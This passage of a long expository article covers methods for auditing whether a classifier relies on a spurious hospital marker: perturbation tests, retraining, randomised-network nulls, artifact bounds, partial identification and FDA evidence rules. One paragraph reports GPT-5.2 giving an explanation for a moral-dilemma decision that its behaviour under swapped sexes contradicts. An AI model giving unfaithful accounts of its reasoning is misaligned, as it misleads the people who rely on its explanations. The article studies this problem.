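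To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so they knew how the resulting explanations should rank. They then removed the most important features first and compared each method's ranking with the correct one. On their scale, −1 is a perfect score and +1 means the ranking is exactly backwards. For heat maps from a method called GradCAM on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, plain deletion scored 0.81 and F-Fidelity scored −0.60. On a second set of photographs, plain deletion scored −0.97 and F-Fidelity scored −1.00. With a simple text classifier, the methods performed almost equally well. F-Fidelity helps most where plain deletion ranks explanations badly, and an auditor often won't know in advance whether that is the case. F-Fidelity also measures the fine-tuned copy, so any conclusion about the product assumes that the copy relies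 on roughly the same features as the original.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues produced their ImageNet figures with a method called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They rank the pixels of every image by an explanation and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour, in both the training and test images. Then they train a new network from scratch. Because this network was trained on modified images, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information. Comparing 18 ways of ranking pixels took a lot of computation, because it required 540 modified datasets and five repeats of each training run.

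In a test of ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, the uninformative features were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the removed features were uninformative. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75 percent of the total) were gone and removal of the informative ones began.

This example illustrates the main objection to ROAR, even though ROAR appears to succeed here. All 16 features share a common noise term, so a linear model fitted to all of them will generally use the uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the informative ones. For example, if x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, then x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly, although x₂ alone reveals nothing about z. The original model therefore used the uninformative features and lost accuracy without them, while the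 retrained model could learn to cancel the noise with the four remaining features. ROAR's result was correct about the data but wrong about which features the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network. They argue that if its accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If its accuracy doesn't fall, the conclusion is weaker, because the same information may be present elsewhere in the input. Suppose the scanner's contrast identifies the hospital as reliably as the marker does. A network retrained on films without markers might then lose no accuracy, even if the product on sale uses the marker on every film.

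Rong and colleagues found a further problem, which is that the shape of the hole can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation highlights the object, so the erased area is on the left for one class and on the right for the other. The new network can learn the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy doesn't fall, and the good explanation gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, I, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. With Y for the class, M for the mask (the pattern of erased pixels) and x′ for the altered image,

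I(x′; Y) = I(x′; Y | M) + I(M; Y) − I(M; Y | x′).

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure, and the second is the information in the mask. The last term offsets the second only if the mask is hard to work out from the altered image. When the removed pixels are filled with a constant value, the mask is obvious, so the last term is zero and does not offset the second. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network given only the masks reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images.

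Filling the holes with the neighbour average hides the mask better than a constant fill does. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with a constant fill and 0.61 with the neighbour average. With the neighbour average, retraining made little difference to the rankings, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between the results with and without it. They therefore dropped the retraining, which reduced the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

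A simple manipulation can raise scores in both versions. Song and colleagues blurred heat maps before using them. Blurring uses no knowledge of the model, so it can't make a heat map more informative about it. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score of Rong and colleagues' version in 78. Song and colleagues trace this to a bias towards blurry masks, which tend to erase compact blocks. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that erasing pixels is all or nothing. If two images differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, accuracy falls only when both pixels are erased, so a heat map that ranks the two correctly scores the same as one that ranks them backwards. They propose shifting the whole image gradually in the direction opposite to the explanation and using an image generator to make the result look natural again.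 Their method still retrains the model, so it is open to the same objection as ROAR. An auditor testing one claim about one product will rarely find retraining worthwhile.

### Models whose reliance is known

The methods so far correct for the artifact but don't show whether the correction worked. To check, an auditor needs a model for which the correct explanation is known. Training a network on artificial data isn't enough, because the network may not use everything that determines the label. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100 percent accuracy while ignoring the centre.

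Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand, so they know which pixels matter to its output. Their main example has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. They also built a second version to imitate how a trained network responds to unfamiliar data. Any colour this version wasn't designed to handle activates extra channels with random connections to the rest of the network, which makes the output unpredictable.

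They then ranked attribution methods with three common perturbation tests and compared the rankings with the truth. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance, deletion removes them, and Sensitivity-N checks whether the scores of a set of pixels add up to the effect of removing them.

| Test | Correlation with the truth, normal network | Correlation with the truth, network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
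|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The artifact made all three tests worse and insertion nearly useless. The size of the effect depends on how strongly Zhang and colleagues made the network react, so the figures don't carry over to real classifiers. Even without a simulated artifact, the tests ranked the methods imperfectly, as the middle column shows. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not study transformers, the design behind current language models.

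For the chest classifier, the auditor could ask the developer to train a few copies on films with the markers shuffled between hospitals. The marker is then useless as a clue during training, so the copies' reliance on it should be close to zero. If the auditor paints over the markers in one of these copies' test films, subtracts the controls and still finds a change of 0.03, the method has an error of about 0.03 on that copy. This check requires several training runs and assumes that the copies react to the painted rectangle much as the product does. To show that the test can also detect real reliance, the auditor needs a positive control, which alters something known to matter.

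### Randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity because they had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar failures in research on neural networks, where several methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. It proposes running the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network and checking whether the real network's results are clearly different.

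The researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, computes it for the real network, and computes it again for B randomised ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.0099. The Type I error rate stays below α for any number of randomised networks, but using more gives finer resolution in p and more power. Randomising the weights needs no training, so most of the computation is in repeating the analysis.

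The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that read some property from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. A third experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word embeddings, which are the model's input, already gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 would be perfect prediction, so part of what looked like the model's work was already in its input. Adding randomised layers on top of the embeddings reduced R² to about 0.38, and the trained layers did better than the randomised ones.

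A randomised network is the right null for testing whether any network would have given this result. With the chest film, however, the concern is that the classifier learned to react to the mask itself. The bias towards "healthy" that Sridhar and colleagues found is how trained classifiers respond to masked scans, and a network with random weights may not share it. If the real classifier reacts to the black rectangle far more than 100 randomised ones do, the cause could be reliance on the marker or a learned reaction to black rectangles. The paper stresses that different nulls suit different questions and lists milder kinds, such as randomising a single block of layers or shuffling the labels, but none of them gives an upper limit for A.

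### Language models

Researchers can also alter a language model's internal state, and the result can be unnatural. In activation patching, they run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, then repeat the corrupted run with one internal state copied in from the normal run. If this restores the original answer, that state helped to produce it. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compares two ways of corrupting the input on a task where the model has to pick which of two statements is illogical. Adding random noise to the word embeddings left the model giving similar probabilities to both answers, as if it no longer understood the task. Replacing a few words so that the illogical statement became logical made the model switch its answer, as it should.

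Yeo and colleagues also compared patching with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that combines many unnatural subsets of the words. They counted how often each method gave the replaced words more importance than the rest. Patching did this in nearly 95 percent of cases, while SHAP did it in only 12 percent of the cases with the logical statement. The comparison favours patching because patching works by restoring the words that the researchers had replaced. Both inputs are now ordinary sentences, but the patched run mixes their internal states, and that mixture may not correspond to any single input.

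Written reasoning has a similar problem. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had much less effect than sentences the model had generated itself. Drawing replacements from the model addresses this. A suitable negative control replaces a sentence with another from the same model that has the same meaning, so any change in the answer is due to the substitution and not to the content.

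It is possible to avoid artificial inputs altogether. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Their questions came from seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and income. For each question they looked for a second real record that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the first. Mayne and colleagues' measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

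gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the gain is 25 percent of the possible improvement (0.05/0.20). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. But in 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and gave a preference for not intervening as its explanation, but it intervened when the sexes were swapped.

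Mayne and colleagues' test uses only real records, so strange data can't cause an artifact. They criticise earlier tests for inserting random words or inventing patients whose details contradict each other. However, their test does not measure R. An accurate explanation gets no credit if the observers could already predict the answer, and when two features change together, the test can't show which one mattered. The test is better suited to a general claim that a model's explanations are informative than to a claim that one feature's effect is below a margin.

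### From the results to an artifact bound

An auditor can calculate *a* from these results as follows. The numbers are invented, and each represents an average over several hundred films from one hospital.

1. Choose the alterations and the control regions before measuring D, so that the result can't influence the choice.
2. Paint the rectangle over many control regions that match the marker in size, shape and brightness. Suppose that 39 regions give falls between 0.055 and 0.105, with an average of 0.08. The corrected change is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04.
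3. Take the largest distance between a control and the average as a first value for a. Here it is 0.025.
4. Repeat the test with a different alteration that has the same comparison film x\*. Suppose that swapping markers between hospitals lowers the probability by 0.03, and swapping them within the hospital lowers it by 0.01. The corrected change is 0.02.
5. Compare the two corrected changes. R is the same in both, so the remaining artifacts differ by 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, and at least one of them must be 0.01 or larger. A bound below 0.01 can't be right for both tests.
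6. Run the procedure on models whose reliance is known, if the developer can supply them. If the largest error is 0.03, raise a to 0.03.

If the corrected change is 0.04 and a = 0.03, reliance lies between 0.01 and 0.07. This range does not include sampling error, which comes from the limited number of films. Adding more films reduces the sampling error but not the artifact bound.

The number of controls in step 2 is chosen to limit the chance that the marker's artifact falls outside their range. If the marker's region is no different from the control regions as far as the artifact is concerned, its artifact is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs from smallest to largest. With K controls, the chance that it falls outside their range is then 2/(K + 1), which is one in three with 5 controls and one in twenty with 39. Regions that largely overlap shouldn't count as separate controls.

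The arithmetic assumes that the classifier reacts to a rectangle the same way in the control regions as it does at the marker, and that assumption is a judgement. The auditor chose the control regions because they shouldn't matter and is testing the marker because it might, so the reactions could differ. For example, a network may be especially sensitive in the corner where it has always seen a marker. The auditor also has to judge whether the control regions are really irrelevant and whether the shuffled-marker copies behave like the product. More data of the same kind won't settle these questions. Two careful auditors could defend bounds of 0.03 and 0.05 from the same controls, so an audit should report both its bound and the reasons for it.

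## What no amount of testing can settle

Testing more films won't help an auditor who is unsure of the artifact bound if the competing hypotheses predict the same data, as the two explanations of the original fall of 0.12 did. Statisticians can measure how far two predictions differ, and that difference limits how well any test can tell the hypotheses apart.

### A limit on every test

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the data if the null hypothesis is true, and P₁ the distribution if the alternative is true. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of results:

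TV = largest value of |P₁(W) − P₀(W)| over all sets of results W

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no results in common. If an average fall above 0.05 has a probability of 0.30 under the alternative and 0.20 under the null, and no other set of results has a larger difference in probability, the distance is 0.10.

Every test has a set of results W that leads the tester to reject the null. The Type I error rate is P₀(W) and the Type II error rate is 1 − P₁(W), so

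Type I + Type II = 1 − [P₁(W) − P₀(W)] ≥ 1 − TV.

The inequality holds because no choice of W can make the bracket larger than TV. If TV is 0.10 and the significance level is 0.05, the Type II error rate is at least 0.85, so power cannot exceed 0.15.

The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) show that the smallest possible sum of the Type I and Type II error rates is exactly 1 − TV. The test that reaches this minimum rejects the null whenever the data are more probable under the alternative. That test may have a Type I error rate well above 5 percent, so the best power available at the 5 percent level can be lower than the bound allows. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) points out that the bound applies only to the sum of the two error rates and does not determine how to divide the error between them.

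More data usually increase the distance. Suppose that the null predicts an average fall of 0.02 and the alternative 0.04, and that the falls for individual films are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 0.08. For one film, the distance is about 0.10, and the best test at the 5 percent level has a power of 0.08. With 100 films, the distance is 0.79 and the power is 0.80, and with 400 films the power is above 0.999.

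*Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) measures the overlap between two distributions on a scale from 0, when they have no results in common, to 1, when they are identical. For any number n of independent observations, the overlap is the single-observation overlap raised to the power n. In the example, an overlap of 0.992 for one film shrinks to about 0.04 for 400 films, but an overlap of exactly 1 stays at 1 however many films are observed.

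### Two accounts of the same fall

After the auditor subtracts the negative controls, the average change on the chest films is 0.04. Let D now stand for this corrected change and A for the artifact remaining in it, so D = R + A still holds. On one account, the classifier ignores the marker (R = 0, A = 0.04). On the other, the whole change is reliance on the marker (R = 0.04, A = 0). If both accounts also predict the same scatter between films, the total variation distance between their predictions is 0, so a test's power to distinguish them can't exceed its significance level at any sample size.

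Suppose that the developer claims reliance below a margin of 0.03, which is true on the first account and false on the second. At a level of 5 percent, a test that guarantees its error rate on both accounts has these chances of passing the claim:

| Who bears the burden | Null hypothesis | Claim true (R = 0, A = 0.04) | Claim false (R = 0.04, A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reliance is at least 0.03 | At most 5% | At most 5% |
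| Auditor | Reliance is below 0.03 | At least 95% | At least 95% |

A true claim passes at most 5 percent of the time if the developer bears the burden, and a false claim fails at most 5 percent of the time if the auditor does. The choice of null hypothesis therefore largely determines the verdict before anyone runs the classifier, and that choice has to be based on the consequences of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one.

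An auditor can get a more decisive test by assuming that A is zero, but loses the guarantee. Suppose the first account is true, and the auditor tests the null hypothesis that reliance is zero while treating the whole change as reliance. With the same standard deviation of 0.08, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level wrongly rejects the null more often as films are added, from 26 percent of the time with 4 films to 80 percent with 25 and more than 99.9 percent with 100.

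Economists call this kind of difficulty an identification problem. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates problems of statistical inference, which come from having a limited sample, from problems of identification, which would remain even with an unlimited sample. The films identify the sum R + A but not R or A separately.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that non-identifiability underlies many of the unreliable results in research on explaining neural networks. Better estimates of uncertainty do not remove it. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence equally well instead of choosing one. For the chest films, those explanations are all the pairs of values for R and A that add up to 0.04. A researcher can shrink this set by restricting which explanations are admissible, as an artifact bound does, or by querying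 the model in richer ways, as negative controls do.

### What an artifact bound adds

If the remaining artifact is no larger than a in either direction, then

D − a ≤ R ≤ D + a.

With D = 0.04 and a = 0.03, this is the earlier range of 0.01 to 0.07. It excludes the account in which the classifier ignores the marker, because that would require an artifact of 0.04. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range without fixing its value.

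The standard example is missing data. Suppose that 80 percent of people answer a yes-or-no survey question and 60 percent of them say yes. If none of the others would have said yes, the share of yes answers in the whole population is 48 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 68 percent. A larger survey with the same response rate would estimate those two limits more precisely, but they would stay 20 points apart.

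To report a range for R, the auditor also has to allow for sampling error. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, give a method that *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) describes as a standard tool. Let s be the standard error of the estimate of D, which is the standard deviation between films divided by the square root of their number. Treating a as known, the 95 percent interval for R runs from

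D − a − c·s to D + a + c·s,

where c solves Φ(c + 2a/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

When a is zero, c is the usual 1.96. When the range is wide compared with the standard error, R can be close to only one end of it, so sampling error could push the interval past R only on that side. The whole 5 percent error allowance can then go to that side, and c falls to 1.645. If c were 1.645 in every case, the interval would contain R only 90 percent of the time when a is close to zero. The equation for c avoids this by varying c smoothly between the two values.

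The intervals below use D = 0.04 and the same standard deviation of 0.08.

| Films | Artifact bound a | 95% interval for R | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | −0.003 to 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 40,000 | 0.03 | 0.009 to 0.071 | 0.061 |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.018 to 0.062 | 0.043 |

No number of films can bring the interval's width below 2a, where a is the artifact bound. Going from 400 films to 40,000 narrows the interval by 0.012, while halving the artifact bound narrows it by 0.03 with no extra films.

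Whether testing can ever establish a non-reliance claim depends on the size of a compared with the margin m. Suppose the classifier ignores the marker, so that D consists entirely of artifact. If m is no larger than a, the data can never exclude reliance as large as m, whatever the actual artifact is. If m is more than twice a, testing enough films will always establish that reliance is below the margin. Between those values, the outcome depends on the actual artifact. With a = 0.03, a developer who bears the burden cannot establish even a true claim at a margin of 0.03, but can establish it at 0.07 given enough films.

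This gives the developer a reason to argue for a small a. But a smaller a is a stronger assumption, and stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that are less credible. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*. An auditor who sets a to zero gets a precise figure for R, but it is only as credible as the assumption that painting over a marker has no side effects.

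A second kind of test can narrow the range more credibly. The marker swap gave a corrected change of 0.02. Suppose its own controls support an artifact bound of 0.01. The swap then puts R at 0.03 or less, and the rectangle puts it at 0.01 or more, so the width of the range shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02. If the two ranges did not overlap, the cause would be either sampling error or a bad artifact bound. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) provides an interval that remains usable when estimated limits cross like this, but the auditor should still investigate the conflict.

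### Related impossibility results

The auditor might look for other evidence, such as attribution scores, a company's explanations to its customers, or statistics on unaltered films. Researchers have proved that each can fail, but their proofs rest on assumptions that an auditor can sometimes avoid.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attribution scores reveal how a model responds to a small change in one feature. One example is whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray. The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has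 both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range under study, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks usually satisfy both assumptions. When both hold, the power of any test that uses only the scores cannot exceed its Type I error rate, so the test detects a given behaviour no more often than it raises a false alarm, as with R and A.

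When a model has only one feature, completeness forces that feature's score to equal f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose two such models both have f(x) = 0.80 and an average output of 0.80, but one is flat around x and the other is steep there. The feature scores zero in both, so the score can't show which model is sensitive to it.

The theorem covers the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all of their experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at detecting whether the output was sensitive to a feature and at finding which direction of change would raise the output. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to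 random guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. They assume that the model is Lipschitz, which means that its output can't change by more than a fixed multiple L of the change in its input. To check whether moving one feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more, the auditor tries n random values in that range. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with probability of at least

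1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92 percent. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits small changes to a few pixels.

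A deletion test also queries the model directly, so the theorem about attribution scores does not apply to it. The auditor learns the value of f at the inputs they can supply, which include the painted film but usually not the comparison film x\*. Better access could make x\* available. For example, if the scanner's software stamps the marker onto a digital film, the hospital may be able to export the same film with another hospital's stamp. The auditor could then run the model on x\* and measure R with no artifact.

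### Auditing with ordinary data

Using only natural inputs would avoid the artifact. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor limited to such inputs, such as a group of customers who pool the decisions and explanations they have received. The auditor sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's yes-or-no decision and an explanation for each. An explanation is a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor wants to estimate how often the rule is wrong for too large a share of its region.

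To check a rule, the auditor needs other data points in the region the rule covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality as the smallest share of the data that any region contains. They prove that the number of points needed grows roughly as 1 divided by the locality, and give an auditing method that needs about that many. If the smallest region holds a millionth of the data, the auditor needs on the order of a million points.

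In high dimensions, the regions can be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere in d dimensions, any linear explanation either misclassifies at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In 21 dimensions, that limit is about one point in 3.5 billion, and an X-ray has many thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel.

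Unlike in the case of R and A, enough data would settle the question here, but nobody could collect that much. The lower bound assumes an unfavourable model and explanation, so a particular audit may be easier. It also doesn't cover SHAP, which specifies no region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model, but they leave open which kinds of access would be enough. An auditor who can submit chosen inputs can create as many points in the region as needed. However, many of those points will be unlike real data, so this solves the shortage of data but introduces an artifact.

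The auditor could also record the marker, the classifier's output and a set of measurements Z of the rest of the film, such as its contrast, on ordinary films, and test whether the output is independent of the marker once Z is known. This is called conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if Z is continuous and the null hypothesis includes every distribution with conditional independence, no valid test has power above its significance level against any alternative, at any sample size.

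The proof hides the marker inside Z. Suppose one measurement in Z is 0.5273 and someone changes its digits from the tenth decimal place onwards to encode the marker. This barely changes the measurement, but the measurement now reveals the marker, so the marker adds no information once Z is known. Conditional independence holds in the altered data and fails in the original, yet the test has to treat the two almost alike.

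The total variation bound needs a small extension to cover this case. Shah and Peters show that some alternatives are at least 1/24 away from every single distribution in the null. But a mixture of many null distributions, with the marker hidden differently in each, can come arbitrarily close to the alternative. A test that keeps its Type I error rate below 5 percent for each of these distributions also rejects less than 5 percent of the time under the mixture, so the bound applies to the mixture.

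Testing becomes feasible again if the auditor excludes possibilities that few people would expect, such as a scanner encoding the hospital in the tenth decimal place. If Z takes only a few values, the auditor can run an ordinary independence test for each value. Otherwise, Shah and Peters propose predicting the marker and the output from Z and testing whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Under further mild conditions, their test is valid in large samples if the mean squared errors in estimating the true averages of the marker and the output given Z have a product that shrinks faster than 1/n. The test can miss dependence that leaves the prediction errors uncorrelated.

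In practice, those averages are hard to estimate well. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, argue that hidden digits do not seem to explain why popular tests so often fail. They found that errors in estimating averages given Z were a major cause of false rejections in the widely used test they studied. The measurements in Z also have to be complete. If Z leaves out how technicians position patients, and positioning differs between hospitals, a classifier that ignores the marker can still produce output that is correlated with it.

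Conditional independence also becomes testable if the distribution of the marker given Z is known, as Shah and Peters note. An auditor who pastes markers onto films at random chooses that distribution and so knows it exactly. The random assignment breaks any link between the marker and patient positioning. But pasting alters these films too, so the auditor still needs a bound on the resulting artifact.

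## How drug and device regulators assign the burden of proof

When the data can't separate reliance from artifact, the party with the burden of proof loses. Medical regulators often see inconclusive evidence, and for most products the law settles in advance who bears that burden. Some of their rules also cover companies that want to show that a difference is small, as the developer does with the hospital marker.

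### Two trials for a new drug

Since 1938, American law has required evidence that a new drug is safe, and since 1962, evidence that it works. The company that wants to sell the drug, called the sponsor, must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The null hypothesis is that the drug is no better than a placebo. If the trials are inconclusive, the sponsor cannot sell the drug, even if it works.

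In *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a revised draft of its guidance for sponsors, FDA lists what a trial has to separate from the drug's effect, including natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. As in D = R + A, a patient's improvement is the drug's effect plus everything else, and the placebo group shows how large everything else is. Painting a rectangle over an irrelevant part of a chest film serves the same purpose less reliably, because the control region and the marker are different parts of the film, whereas sponsors assign patients to the placebo group at random, so the two groups differ only by chance.

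For decades FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring at least two successful trials, as Steinbrook recounts in *Outrage of the Month* (2026), a column for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Sponsors usually test at a one-sided significance level of 0.025. A drug with no effect then passes one trial 1 time in 40. If chance alone causes the errors and the trials are independent, it passes both

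1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600

of the time.

Multiplying the trials' false positive rates doesn't work for errors that the trials share. FDA warns in the revised draft that exact repeats of a trial are vulnerable to the same systematic biases, and that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive. Repeated tests of the developer's claim that the classifier relies on the lungs can also share a bias. Suppose that the classifier doesn't use the lungs, but a black rectangle over them lowers the predicted probability by an average of 0.04 because it looks strange. With a standard deviation of 0.08 between films, a test on 25 films at the 0.025 level will wrongly confirm the claim 71 percent of the time. Two such tests on separate films will both confirm it about half the time, rather than the 1 time in 1,600 that multiplying the 0.025 levels would suggest.

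### One trial as the default

Congress changed the law in 1997 to let FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence". For years this was officially an exception. In February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that this combination would be the default. At the time, Prasad ran FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, and Makary was the commissioner.

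Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic, which they give as 250 false positives in 10,000 for one trial and 6 for two, but argue that it describes companies testing inert substances. Companies now usually know how a drug is supposed to act and can measure whether it changes the relevant biology, so a second trial is only one of several ways to make a result credible. Pivotal trials can also take years, and Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for each one. They add that a poor control group or a badly chosen outcome can produce misleading results however many trials are run, and that reviewers will look more closely at a trial when it is the only one they have to assess.

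The first argument is about how many of the drugs in trials work. The table covers 1,000 drugs tested in unbiased trials with 80 percent power and leaves out any confirmatory evidence.

| Drugs that work, out of 1,000 | Successful trials required | Effective drugs approved | Ineffective drugs approved | Share of approved drugs that are ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 80 | 22.5 | 22% |
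| 100 | 2 | 64 | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 1 | 400 | 12.5 | 3% |
| 500 | 2 | 320 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

If half the drugs work, dropping the second trial lets through about 12 more ineffective drugs and 80 more effective ones. If only a tenth work, more than a fifth of the drugs approved on one trial are ineffective. In the revised draft it published in June 2026, FDA likewise says that the usual significance level of 0.025 may be too lenient for a single trial when there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. FDA may accept a higher level for a severe disease with no good treatment, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug does more harm in that case.

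FDA's revised draft guidance never uses the word "default". FDA generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. It may still recommend a second trial, for instance if the first left out some of the people who would take the drug. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), thinks the draft could shift the burden onto FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The statute still requires the sponsor to show that the drug works, but FDA may have to explain why the sponsor's evidence isn't enough.

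Much of the criticism concerned how the two officials made the change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asking whether anyone else was consulted and what data supported the decision. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the reasoning sensible but wanted far more detail than a short article could provide. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run FDA's drug centre, named the policy as one of his reasons for leaving. Steinbrook asked whether the new default was official policy or only the personal view of the two officials, both of whom have since left those posts.

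Practice may change less than policy. Califf said that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drugs were most often supported by one study, and worries that the evidence has become weaker. Europe has accepted single trials since 2001, provided the result is exceptionally compelling. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (December 2026), European Medicines Agency (EMA) leaders oppose making one trial a rigid default. The comment period on FDA's draft closed in September.

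### Proving that a new drug is not much worse

Sponsors can't always use a placebo. If an existing treatment prevents deaths, withholding it would be unethical, so the sponsor runs a non-inferiority trial, in which it tries to show that the new drug isn't much worse than the existing one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to design one, and EMA opened a consultation on its own draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, in November 2025.

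Let C be the benefit of the existing drug, T the benefit of the new one and M the margin, which the sponsor fixes in advance. The hypotheses are

null: C − T ≥ M

alternative: C − T < M.

In a non-inferiority trial, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the control drug by at least a margin M, so the sponsor has to prove that the difference is smaller than M. The sponsor calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for C − T, the control drug's effect minus the new drug's, and succeeds if the upper end is below M. A small trial can fail even if it finds no average difference between the drugs, because its interval may be wide enough to include M.

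The FDA uses two margins to compare a new drug with an existing one. M1 is the existing drug's whole effect over a placebo, as estimated from past trials. A new drug that falls short of the existing one by less than M1 must have some effect. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, and it can't exceed M1. The FDA applies M1 strictly but may use judgement when a result narrowly misses M2.

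The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. The existing drug, streptokinase, had reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points in earlier placebo-controlled trials, with a 95 percent lower limit of 2.1 points. FDA took the cautious figure, 2.1, as M1. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. If P is the outcome on a placebo, then

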